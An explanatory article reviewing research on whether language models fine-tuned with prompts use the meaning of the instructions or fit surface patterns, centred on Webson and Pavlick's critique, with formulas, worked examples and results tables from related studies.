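# Do models fine-tuned with prompts understand the task or match surface patterns? The Webson and Pavlick critique

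## How prompt-based fine-tuning works

Prompt-based fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a single task with few labelled examples. A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. A researcher wraps each labelled example in a fixed piece of text, usually a sentence that seems to state the task, and leaves a blank for the answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, until the right word scores highest at the blank. Many researchers assumed that the added sentence works as an instruction, as it would for a person. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) found that many models learn just as fast from a sentence unrelated to the task, which casts doubt on that assumption.

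### From a classifier head to a blank

Webson and Pavlick open with a thought experiment. A person sees a pair of sentences. The first is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet", and the second is the same except that it leaves out "No" and "yet". The person has to respond with 0 or 1 and earns a reward for a correct response, but nobody explains what the digits mean. The person would probably need a lot of trial and error to work out what earns the reward. If the experimenter instead asked, in English, whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct, most people could answer at once.

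The version with digits corresponds to fine-tuning through a classifier head, which became standard practice with Google's BERT model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) put a special marker in front of every input and used the network's final vector at that marker, a list of numbers $h$, as a summary of the whole input. The classifier head is a new output layer on top of this vector. It is a matrix $W$ with one row per label, and the score of label $y$ is $W_y \cdot h$. Training adjusts the head and the rest of the network together. The rows of $W$ start as random numbers and the labels are only indices, so nothing links label 1 to a meaning before training. For a task with two labels, the head adds 2,048 new parameters to RoBERTa-large, a model of the BERT type. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) argue that so many new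 parameters are hard to learn from, say, 32 examples.

Prompt-based fine-tuning uses the pretrained model's existing output layer instead of a new classification head. That layer has a learned vector $w$ for each word in the vocabulary, which it uses to score the word at a blank. If "yes" stands for one label and "no" for the other, the label scores are $w_{\text{yes}} \cdot h_{\text{blank}}$ and $w_{\text{no}} \cdot h_{\text{blank}}$, where $h_{\text{blank}}$ is the model's hidden vector at the blank. Gao and colleagues point out that the method adds no parameters. The vectors for "yes" and "no" start with their pretrained values, and the model still predicts words in running text, as it did in pretraining.

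A prompted model is therefore less like the person in the thought experiment than it seems. Replacing a head with a prompt adds English text to the input, but it also replaces a random output layer with a trained one. If the prompted model then learns faster, the text may have helped as an instruction, or the trained output layer may explain most of the improvement. An experimenter can't separate these explanations by comparing the two methods, and has to keep the output words fixed and change only the text.

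Classifier heads remain the usual choice for BERT-type models, and with plenty of training data they perform about as well as prompt-based fine-tuning. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, fine-tuned a recent model of this type on the full training sets of seven classification tasks. On MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, predicting a word at a blank gave 91.03% accuracy and a classifier head gave 90.8%. The word-predicting model also had an extra round of training on other tasks, so even that small gap is hard to attribute to the prediction method. Prompt-based fine-tuning is of interest mainly for small training sets, where researchers have measured large gains.

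### Template, target words, probability and loss

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) gives the formal definitions. A prompt is one template together with one set of target words. The template is a function $P$ that turns an input $x$ into a text $P(x)$ with exactly one blank. The target words are the values of a second function, $v$, which maps each label to a different word in the model's vocabulary. Schick and Schütze call $P$ a "pattern" and $v$ a "verbalizer".

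For the Iraq example, $x$ is the pair of sentences, and one of Webson and Pavlick's templates is:

`Given {premise} Should we assume that "{hypothesis}" is true? ____`

The first sentence fills the premise slot and the second fills the hypothesis slot. The target words are $v(\text{entailment}) = \text{yes}$ and $v(\text{non-entailment}) = \text{no}$.

Let $s(y \mid x)$ be the raw score that the model gives to the word $v(y)$ at the blank in $P(x)$. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, turns them into probabilities:

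$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y \mid x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y' \mid x)}}$$

The sum runs over the labels of the task, so only the target words compete. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label over all examples in the training set $T$:

$$L = -\sum_{(x, y) \in T} \log p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11, so the probabilities are 0.73 for "yes" and 0.27 for "no". In the Iraq example "no" is right, so the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. If "yes" were right, the loss would be 0.31. The next training step changes weights throughout the network to lower the loss, which here means lowering the score for "yes" and raising the score for "no".

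Only the gap between the two scores matters, so 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same probabilities. A third word, such as "perhaps", could outscore both without affecting the result. Webson and Pavlick likewise count a prediction as correct if the right target word outscores the wrong one. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) note a weakness of this "rank classification": a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which leaves less for the word "yes" itself.

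These formulas don't require the template to describe the task. The template affects the calculation only through the model's vector at the blank, so the loss is defined whether the template is a clear question, an unrelated line from a cookbook or empty. Schick and Schütze's templates for sentence pairs contain hardly any instruction. One of them is `"[first sentence]"? [blank], "[second sentence]"`. Webson and Pavlick describe such templates as basically null templates (templates without added words) with some variation in punctuation.

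The original method also required each target word to be a single token, one of the words or word fragments in the model's vocabulary. If a model splits "terrible" into "terri" and "ble", the word does not fit in one blank. Schick and Schütze's follow-up, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), extended the method to answers of several tokens by using several blanks. According to The Gradient's overview of the field, *Prompting*, the approach still favours tasks that fit a fill-in-the-blank format, with fairly short inputs and few possible labels.

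In their full procedure, Schick and Schütze fine-tune a separate model on each of several prompts, then use the models together to label a large set of unlabelled text. They then train an ordinary classifier, with a classification head, on those labels. Using several prompts is practical because nobody knows in advance which will do well, but it blends the effects of the individual templates. Webson and Pavlick left out the labelling step and the pooling of prompts so that they could measure each template separately.

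### Models, data and neighbouring methods

Language models differ in which words they can use to make a prediction. To pretrain BERT, a masked model, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and trained the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the example of "The early bird catches the worm" with "early" and "worm" removed. A left-to-right model predicts each token from only the preceding ones. A masked model can therefore use a template with a blank between the two sentences, while a left-to-right model needs the blank at the end. Webson and Pavlick's main masked model is ALBERT, with 235 million parameters. Their largest model is OpenAI's GPT-3, a left-to-right model with 175 billion.

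Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Some datasets have a third label for pairs in which the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. Webson and Pavlick mainly use Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a collection of pairs annotated by experts. Their version has two labels and 2,490 training examples, the first of which is the Iraq pair. A model that answered "yes" to every RTE test pair would score 52.7%, so accuracy in the low fifties is little evidence that a model can do the task.

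The number of shots is the number of labelled examples a model gets for a task, so zero-shot means none. Webson and Pavlick's main comparisons run from 0 to 256 shots. Gao and colleagues instead count examples per label, so their 16 examples per label make 32 shots on a two-label task. Fine-tuning passes over the same small set of examples many times (up to 30 times for most of Webson and Pavlick's models). Because results at this scale depend heavily on which examples are drawn, Webson and Pavlick repeat each fine-tuning run with four random draws, and within a draw every template gets the same examples.

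In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights. Labelled examples go into the input one after another, followed by a new case without its answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 this way, typically with 10 to 100 examples, as many as the model's input window would hold. The paper uses "few-shot" only when the weights stay fixed, whereas work on prompt-based fine-tuning usually uses it to mean updating the weights on a few examples. Webson and Pavlick had to test GPT-3 through in-context learning because OpenAI's limits on fine-tuning made that method impractical, and on RTE they could fit only 16 examples in the input. Their GPT-3 results therefore come from a related method and can be compared only indirectly with those from their fine-tuned models.

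Instruction tuning also changes the weights, but it trains on many tasks at once so that the model can carry out an instruction for a new task with no examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning in the narrower sense fits a model to one task under one prompt. Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned a left-to-right model with 137 billion parameters on a mixture of 62 existing datasets. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, most of them instructions for its task, and tested the model on kinds of task they had kept out of training. To test NLI, for example, they trained on no NLI data. Webson and Pavlick test both sorts of fine-tuning. T0, the instruction-tuned model they test, was trained on hundreds of prompts but none for NLI, which is a major reason they chose NLI for the study.

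### Two questions that the debate runs together

"Does the model understand the prompt?" can mean two different questions, and each needs its own experiment. The first is whether the meaning of the instruction affects what the model does. The second is whether the model does the task as intended or relies on surface cues, which are features that happen to predict the label in a dataset. For NLI, doing the task as intended means working out what follows from the premise.

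To test whether the instruction affects learning, an experimenter changes the template and keeps the examples and target words the same. If the template's meaning matters, a model should need fewer shots with a correct description of the task than with an irrelevant sentence, and this advantage should shrink as the examples make the task clear. Misleading templates allow a more precise prediction at zero shots. One of Webson and Pavlick's templates asks whether the text is grammatically correct. Every text in RTE is grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%. If the template's meaning has no effect, the learning curves for correct, irrelevant and misleading templates should be roughly the same.

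Webson and Pavlick treat a difference in accuracy between the kinds of template as necessary for understanding but not sufficient, and rightly, since a stray question mark can also change accuracy. Equal accuracy doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. A person may understand an instruction perfectly and still do no better with it, because the task is too hard or because they choose to ignore it. Task difficulty is a serious concern at zero shots, where most models barely beat guessing. It is much less of a concern after a few dozen examples, when the models can clearly do the task to some degree.

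Testing whether a model relies on surface cues requires the reverse design, with the prompt fixed and the test data changed. In the Iraq pair, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and in many NLI datasets such overlap correlates with entailment. A model that relied on overlap would answer "yes" here and be wrong, because of the word "No". A challenge set collects many pairs in which the cue would lead to the wrong answer. A model that works out what follows from the premise should keep most of its accuracy on such a set, while one that depends on the cue should fall below chance, however well it scores on ordinary test data. Brown and colleagues raised a general concern that large models fine-tuned on narrow datasets can exploit accidental correlations, so their benchmark scores may exaggerate what they can do.

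Whether a model benefits from the instruction in its template and whether it learns real entailment are separate questions. A model might gain nothing from the template and still learn entailment from 64 examples, in which case it would do equally well under every template and also perform well on the challenge set. Another might learn faster from a correct instruction and still rely on word overlap. The two questions also interact, which complicates any null result. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that a critic could say models always take the shortcut in NLI, so the meaning of the instruction never affects the result, but that it would matter for a model able to reason about entailment properly. They doubt that their models rely on shortcuts alone, but leave separating the two abilities to future work.

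## The view that a prompt works as a task instruction

On this view, the text around an input helps a model for the same reason a sentence of explanation helps a person. Webson and Pavlick name three groups who explicitly argue for this view: Schick and Schütze, Brown and colleagues, and the team behind Natural-Instructions, a collection of tasks with written instructions.

### Why a few examples may not be enough

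Schick and Schütze begin with three short restaurant reviews. The first calls a pizza the best its writer has ever had, the second complains that better sushi is available for half the price, and the third calls a pizza average and not worth the price. Suppose the first review is labelled A and the second B. If the labels record the kind of food, the third review is an A because it is about pizza. If they record whether the customer was happy, it is a B. Both rules fit the two labelled reviews, so those examples alone don't determine the third label. Once someone explains that the task is to spot remarks about prices, the third review is plainly a B.

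Enough labelled examples would also identify the task without a description. If an ideal learner starts with 64 equally plausible rules and each example eliminates half of those that remain, it needs six examples to find the right rule. A description that identifies the rule makes all six unnecessary. So if models use descriptions in this way, a prompt should replace a certain number of training examples and help most when examples are scarce.

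The argument shows that a description contains information that a few examples lack, but not that a model extracts that information from the description. The information can also come from other sources, such as the target words. If these were "pizza" and "sushi", for instance, nobody would need a description to label the third review.

Schick and Schütze's own results have the same ambiguity. With ten labelled examples, RoBERTa-large with a classifier head scored 25.0% at sorting news into four topics, no better than guessing, while their prompt-based procedure scored 87.5%. The advantage vanished with 1,000 examples, when both methods scored 86.9%, although on MNLI the procedure still led by 85.3% to 73.1%. The procedure also used unlabelled text and pooled several prompts, so these gaps don't measure the effect of a task description. The model's results before fine-tuning are more informative.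 It averaged 69.5% on the news task with no labelled examples, but four of the six news templates added only punctuation and a blank, so the target words "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Tech" probably account for most of that accuracy.

Brown and colleagues note that a person can usually take on a new language task after a brief directive or a couple of demonstrations, and they wanted language models to have the same flexibility. They therefore treat the model's text input as a specification of the task. In one test, models did better at removing random symbols from a word when the input included a description of the task. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations and 71.2% with as many as would fit in its input.

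Brown and colleagues also point out that instructions can be ambiguous. Someone who asks for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash has not said which columns to include, and one example would make that clear. Brown and colleagues take no position on whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its input or recognises one from pretraining. The difference matters for the instruction view because a model that only has to recognise a familiar task may need a hint rather than an explanation.

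### How many examples a prompt is worth

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured how many training examples a prompt saves. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, once with a classifier head and once with a prompt. The tasks were MNLI and seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding problems. For each task they started with 10 training examples and increased the number in steps up to the full training set, with four runs at every step and 1,892 runs in total. They took their templates from Schick and Schütze but did not use unlabelled data or pool prompts.

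This gives two learning curves per task, one for the head and one for the prompt, with accuracy plotted against the number of training examples. At each size Le Scao and Rush recorded the best result so far, so the curves never fall. They then took the band of accuracies that both curves cover and asked how many more examples the head needs to reach each level in it. The mean of that difference over the band is the "average data advantage". If the band runs from $a_0$ to $a_1$, and the head and the prompt need $n_H(a)$ and $n_P(a)$ examples to reach accuracy $a$, then

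$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{a_1 - a_0}\int_{a_0}^{a_1} \bigl(n_H(a) - n_P(a)\bigr)\,da$$

The integral is the area between the two curves, and the division by the height of the band leaves a number of examples.

Suppose, to take made-up figures, that the head reaches 60% accuracy with 100 examples, 70% with 300 and 80% with 800. The prompted model gets there with 20, 100 and 500. The gaps are 80, 200 and 300 examples. With straight lines between these points, the area is

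$$10 \times \frac{80 + 200}{2} + 10 \times \frac{200 + 300}{2} = 3{,}900$$

The band spans 20 percentage points, so the average advantage is 3,900 / 20 = 195 examples. At the bottom of the band, the prompt saves only 80 examples. The average depends heavily on the upper part of the curves, where both models already have a lot of data.

The table shows the results for the six tasks on which Le Scao and Rush also ran a control with meaningless target words. The figures are numbers of training examples, with standard deviations across different selections of runs.

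| Task | Prompt over head | First names over head | Usual target words over first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 | 150 ± 252 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 | 299 ± 81 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 384 ± 378 | 309 ± 320 | 74 ± 56 |
| RTE (entailment) | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 | 404 ± 68 |
| CB (entailment) | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 | 78 ± 2 |
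| WiC (same word sense or not) | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 | −354 ± 166 |

On the other two tasks, the prompt's advantage was 288 ± 242 examples for COPA, which tests causes and effects, and 281 ± 137 for WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to. The prompt therefore did better on seven of the eight tasks, though for COPA and MultiRC the uncertainty is nearly as large as the effect. On WiC, the prompted model needed more data than the head. Le Scao and Rush used the best template for each task, which slightly favors the prompt. The saving of 3,500 examples on MNLI is averaged over a long curve, because that training set has 392,702 examples, so someone with 50 examples shouldn't expect the same saving.

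Webson and Pavlick accept the basic result but dispute the explanation. Their own ALBERT models gained most from prompts when there were few examples, and the two methods performed similarly on the full RTE training set. This comparison can't establish why prompts help, because prompting also lets the model use its pretrained output layer.

Le Scao and Rush themselves reported two findings that fit poorly with the instruction view. One is that the choice of template hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a prompt acts as a description, different valid descriptions should help to different degrees. But on nearly every task, the learning curves for different templates overlapped, and the random variation between runs was larger than any benefit from choosing a better template. The exception was BoolQ with little data, where one template did significantly better than the rest.

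This finding is weaker evidence against the instruction view than it looks. Two clear explanations of the same task should help a person about equally, so the view is consistent with valid templates performing alike. It would be much harder to reconcile with an invalid template that performed just as well, but Le Scao and Rush did not test any.

Their other finding comes from the control in the table, which kept the templates but replaced target words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names that had no meaning for the task before training. On MNLI, the prompt with first names had an advantage worth 3,355 examples, almost as large as the original prompt's 3,506. With enough data, the model evidently learned what the names stood for and still benefited from the rest of the set-up. That benefit could come from the description in the template, or just from filling in a blank as in pretraining.

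The RTE result is harder to reconcile with the instruction view. The template still contained the right question, yet the model with first names as answer words needed 122 more examples than the classifier head. A person who understood the question would only have to work out which name meant yes, which should take a few trials. On CB, a very small dataset, the names cut the prompt's advantage from 90 examples to 12. So a correct template with meaningless answer words gave little or no advantage when training data was scarce, which is when a task description should help most. Webson and Pavlick later varied target words and templates together to compare their effects.

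Schick and Schütze studied the effect of wording again in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2022). They wrote 23 templates for each of three tasks: sorting news, sorting questions by topic and predicting the star rating of a review. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base under each template with 10 and with 100 examples. Templates that posed the task as a question did best on average, followed by short prompts of a few words, then punctuation alone, then null templates. The order was the same for every task and both training sizes, and it mostly held for BERT and ALBERT. They concluded that models can benefit considerably from written instructions even when fine-tuned.

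That is better evidence than a comparison with a classifier head, because the output layer and the target words stay the same. But the templates that describe the task more fully also contain more words and look more like ordinary text. Testing an irrelevant question of the same length would have shown whether the content mattered. Schick and Schütze did test templates made of random words, but they paired them with random target words, so we can't attribute the poor results to the templates alone. They also ran their full procedure on RAFT, a benchmark of practical classification tasks, and came close to the accuracy of non-experts on 7 of the 11 tasks. That is a good argument for using prompts, regardless of why they work.

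### Instructions for unfamiliar tasks

Fine-tuning on a single task gives a model labelled examples to learn from, so it may not need a description of the task. An unfamiliar task is a better test of whether instructions help. In *Natural-Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected 61 tasks with the instructions that dataset builders had written for paid annotators. They divided each set of instructions into parts, including a one-sentence prompt, a longer definition, things to avoid, and solved examples. They argue that a model that understands such instructions should be able to generalise to any task that instructions can define.

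They fine-tuned BART, a fairly small text-generating model, on some of the tasks and tested it on others. They also tested a version of GPT-3 without further training. The models answered in free text, and their answers were scored from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the expected answer.

| Text given along with the test case | BART | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | not tested |
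| Prompt | 20 | 30 |
| Prompt and definition | 30 | 35 |
| Prompt and solved examples | 23 | 41 |
| Prompt, definition and solved examples | 33 | 44 |
| Solved examples only | 20 | 31 |

Training BART on more tasks kept raising its scores on new tasks when it was given instructions, but brought no tangible improvement without them. Avia Efrat and Omer Levy had found in 2020 that language models failed to follow even simplified annotator instructions. Mishra and colleagues attribute their different results to having broken the instructions into smaller tasks with a consistent layout.

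Webson and Pavlick reply that Mishra and colleagues count solved examples as part of the instructions. GPT-3 gained most from those examples and only mildly from the task definition. Webson and Pavlick argue that if the examples are excluded, the two papers' results agree that a description of the task is "only modestly beneficial" compared with none.

The reply is right that the headline gains combine the effects of the definition and the examples. Its argument fits the GPT-3 scores, where the definition adds 5 points to the prompt and the examples add 11. It doesn't fit the BART scores, where the definition adds 10 points and the examples add 3. GPT-3 already had a one-sentence prompt, so the 5 points measure only what a longer description adds. Mishra and colleagues did not test GPT-3 with no instructions because the task would have been under-defined. When GPT-3 had the solved examples,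 adding the one-sentence prompt raised its score from 31 to 41, which seems too large a gain to call "modest".

The definition helped most with classification, the kind of task that NLI belongs to, raising BART's score from 7 to 50 and GPT-3's from 14 to 40. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a few examples are a poor way to define a class, as Schick and Schütze also argue. But some of the gain may come from learning which words to use, since a definition may list the permitted labels and a model that writes freely scores badly if it uses other words. This cannot happen under Webson and Pavlick's scoring, which compares only the two target words.

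The most impressive results for this view came later in 2021 from two instruction-tuned models. FLAN, trained by Wei and colleagues, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when they used the best template for each, and on 10 it also beat GPT-3 with examples in the input. Instruction tuning helped greatly on tasks that people would naturally state as instructions, such as NLI and translation. On seven commonsense and pronoun tasks that amounted to finishing a text, FLAN beat the same model without instruction tuning on only three. This is the pattern to expect if models use instructions, since, as Wei and colleagues explain, an instruction is largely redundant when the task is to finish a text, which the model already learned to do in pretraining.

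Wei and colleagues also tested whether training on many tasks would be enough without instructions. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another in which a label such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French" replaced the instruction. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on new kinds of task. This is the most direct support for the instruction view among these early results, but the version trained on bare inputs was given instructions only at test time, so it may have done worse because the format was unfamiliar. Training a version on fluent but irrelevant instructions would have separated the two explanations. The benefit also depended on model size, since instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks.

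T0 had 11 billion parameters, far fewer than FLAN. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained it on prompts from 36 contributors, who had to make them understandable to a fluent English speaker new to the task. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not trained on. Training on more prompts per dataset raised the median score on new tasks and made results depend less on the wording. A model would behave like this if it had become better at reading instructions, and so could cope with any reasonable phrasing, or if it had learned to pay less attention to the phrasing.

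Sanh and colleagues call the instruction view the leading explanation for the success of prompts, but they cite Webson and Pavlick's challenge to it (Webson worked on both papers) and remain agnostic about why prompts help. They claim only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks, and that this training helps models with new tasks.

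## The view that a prompt works as a fitted pattern

On the fitted-pattern view, a prompt helps a language model by putting the input into a form in which the right answer word tends to occur, and training improves the match. Searching a large body of text for birthplaces can work in a similar way. Someone can search for the phrase "was born in" and note the names on either side. This works because English writers often put those words between a person and a place, even though the phrase doesn't explain what a birthplace is. The fitted-pattern view is a reconstruction from several lines of work, and Webson and Pavlick don't propose it themselves.

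### A matching rule with a soft edge

A template with the target words "yes" and "no" amounts to a rule that answers entailment if "yes" fits the blank and non-entailment if "no" fits. A language model measures fit by the probability it gives each word at the blank, so "yes" can fit a text that nobody has written, provided the text resembles others in which "yes" appeared. Hardly any new input would pass a stricter test that required the completed text to occur in a large corpus, because very few pairs of sentences have ever appeared with "yes" between them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights until the fit agrees with the labels. A researcher who tries several templates and keeps the best one also fits the rule itself to the model and the data.

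van de Kar, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Prompt, Search!*, built the strict version and compared it with the soft one. For reviews, they searched part of a web corpus for phrases such as "was good" and took the next sentence as a positive example. For NLI, they looked for neighbouring sentences joined by a word such as "Therefore", which they counted as entailment, or "However", which they counted as contradiction. They then trained RoBERTa-base, with an ordinary classifier head, on up to 40,000 of these examples per label. Across 12 datasets it averaged 72.0%. Prompting the same model with the same target words and comparable templates gave 63.2%. Neither method used labelled data, although the search method did use prompting to filter out some doubtful examples, which helped modestly. Van de Kar and colleagues conclude that prompting works partly because the pretraining text already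 contains examples of the task, in a form that a plain search can find.

The evidence is weakest on RTE, the dataset that matters most to Webson and Pavlick, where the search method scored 62.6% and prompting 61.4%. The two methods also did best with different patterns. On the sentiment datasets, search scored 85.5% with a "love" and "hate" pattern and 72.0% with a "good" and "bad" one, while prompting scored 73.1% and 78.1%. If prompting were only a softened search, the same patterns should have suited both. Van de Kar and colleagues accept that other factors are probably involved.

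Jiang, Xu and colleagues had connected prompts with text search before these experiments. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), they borrowed a technique from relation extraction, which collects facts using search phrases like "was born in". They found Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact and turned the words in between into a template. They tested the templates by asking BERT, with its weights unchanged, to recall 41 kinds of fact. For religion, "x who converted to y" beat the handwritten "x is affiliated with the y religion" by 60 points. For a player's position, replacing "plays in" with "plays at" raised accuracy by 23 points, though a person would treat both versions as the same question. The largest gains came where the handwritten template had complicated syntax or unusual wording, as one would expect if the model responds to familiar phrasing.

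It is less clear how closely such templates fit one particular model. Jiang and colleagues also combined several templates and learned how much weight to give each. When they learned the weights on BERT-large and used them on BERT-base, accuracy fell only from 38.9% to 38.7%. The drop was larger, from 42.3% to 38.7%, when they used weights learned on BERT-base on ERNIE, a model with added information about people, places and things. The templates seem to fit the way people write about these facts more than they fit a particular network.

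### What could speed up learning without an instruction

If the template doesn't instruct the model, something else must explain why a prompted model needs fewer examples than one with a classifier head. Two possible explanations are the pretrained output layer and the fill-in-the-blank format, neither of which is used with a classifier head. *PERFECT* (2022), which presents a few-shot method without handwritten prompts, describes the classifier head's mismatch with pretraining as its main drawback.

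A test by Gao and colleagues shows how much format can matter. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per label on SNLI, an NLI dataset with three labels. Every template used the target words "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", and none contained instructions.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| premise ? [blank] , hypothesis | 77.2% |
| premise . [blank] , hypothesis | 76.2% |
| premise ? [blank] hypothesis | 74.9% |
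| premise hypothesis [blank] | 65.8% |
| hypothesis ? [blank] , premise | 62.9% |
| Classifier head, no blank | 48.4% |

Replacing the classifier head with a blank at the end, with no added text, raised the score by 17 points. Moving the blank to a better position and adding two punctuation marks raised it by another 11. The best arrangement is also the one most like ordinary English, where "yes" or "no" often follows a question mark and opens a reply. The instruction view doesn't predict these differences, but it is compatible with them, because a written instruction might have added still more.

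The model may also start with useful probabilities. If it already gives "great" a higher probability than "terrible" after a positive review, it needs little training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that before any fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base was far better than chance at judging reviews but close to chance on most sentence-pair tasks, including RTE. Good starting probabilities therefore can't explain much of the benefit on RTE, which leaves the output layer and the format as possible explanations.

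### Templates with no words

Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, tested these explanations by removing parts of the prompt. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and ALBERT on eight datasets with K = 16, meaning 16 training examples per label, and used another 16 per label to decide when to stop. They repeated each run with ten random draws of examples. They compared six kinds of prompt:

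- templates and target words from earlier work
- templates and target words that they wrote by intuition, without trying them out
- the earlier templates with a random vector in place of each word, which training then adjusted
- null templates with the earlier target words
- the earlier templates with random target words
- null templates with random target words

The prompts from earlier work did best on average, but it's unclear how their creators chose them, and Logan and colleagues suspect that large validation sets may have helped. With RoBERTa, null templates won on more datasets than the prompts written by intuition, which for NLI read "Premise: … Hypothesis: … Label:". Even null templates with random target words significantly beat the classifier head on three datasets with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT. No one chose the words in those prompts, so part of the benefit must come from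 using the pretrained output layer to predict a word at a blank.

The next table gives RoBERTa's scores for written and null templates with the same target words. MRPC, QQP and CB use the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the others use accuracy. In the last two columns, training changed only the bias terms, constants added inside the network that make up about 0.1% of its parameters.

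| Dataset | Text in the written template | Classifier head | Written | Null | Written, biases only | Null, biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | punctuation | 54.5 | 68.8 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| MNLI (entailment) | punctuation | 39.4 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| CB (entailment) | punctuation | 74.3 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 90.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | punctuation | 58.2 | 57.4 | 65.8 | 62.3 | 66.4 |
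| MRPC (paraphrases) | "and", "have … meanings" | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.1 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | "and", "have … meanings" | 61.9 | 62.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 65.1 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | "Question:", "Answer:" | 51.0 | 63.9 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | "It was" | 72.9 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 92.1 | 89.6 |

With all weights tuned, the eight scores average 61.3 for the classifier head, 69.9 for the null template and 72.1 for the written template. The null template, which has no text, therefore achieves about four fifths of the written template's gain over the classifier head. For ALBERT, the averages are 58.1, 70.0 and 74.2, and the null template achieves about three quarters of the gain.

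Removing the written template lowered scores by 14 points on RTE and 5 on MNLI, but this is not good evidence for the instruction view, because the template for these datasets adds only punctuation and so contains no instruction. The RTE result is also hard to explain on the fitted-pattern view, since the null template did no better than the classifier head even though it used the pretrained output layer. When only the bias terms were tuned, the two templates scored about the same, at 64.9 and 65.4. Training all the weights on 32 examples may be too erratic for the null template to work reliably.

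MRPC and QQP offer a better test because their written template nearly states the task. In it, two sentences "have [blank] meanings", and the answer is "similar" or "different". When Logan and colleagues tuned all the weights, the null template scored higher on both datasets with both models, though it kept "similar" and "different" as target words, which may hint at the task. When they tuned only the biases, the written template scored higher, slightly with RoBERTa but by 14 points on MRPC and 9 on QQP with ALBERT. Some very short additions also helped. "It was" added 9 points on film reviews with RoBERTa, and the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" added 20 on BoolQ with ALBERT. Neither addition explains the task, but both make the target word a more natural continuation.

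Webson and Pavlick cite the same paper for a different finding, that handwritten prompts on average beat prompts found by automatic search, and they see this as a reason to take the instruction view seriously. In their own experiments, null templates did far worse on average than other templates. An exception was ALBERT with a null template that put the blank between premise and hypothesis, as Logan and colleagues did for RTE. After 32 shots, ALBERT learned nearly as fast with this template as with the average instruction.

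Logan and colleagues say their results don't contradict the many reports that small changes to a prompt have large effects. In their view, the prompt is extremely important only when the model isn't fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can correct a poor fit between the model and the template, but with fixed weights the input is the only way to adapt the model to the task. RoBERTa scored 48.0% on MNLI with fixed weights and examples in its input, but 61.6% after fine-tuning with a null template. These experiments show that a fine-tuned model can often do without an instruction, but not that a model with fixed weights ignores one.

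### Prompts that read as nonsense

If a template only has to fit, it need not be a sentence. In 2020, Taylor Shin and colleagues published AutoPrompt, an algorithm that searches a model's vocabulary for a useful sequence of tokens. It uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in the input would affect the loss, to guide the search. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, ran AutoPrompt on OPT-1.3b, a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion parameters. To find the continent of a place x, AutoPrompt produced "x Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which worked better than "x belongs to the continent of". The template is mostly nonsense, but it has some relevant content, since Antarctica is a continent.

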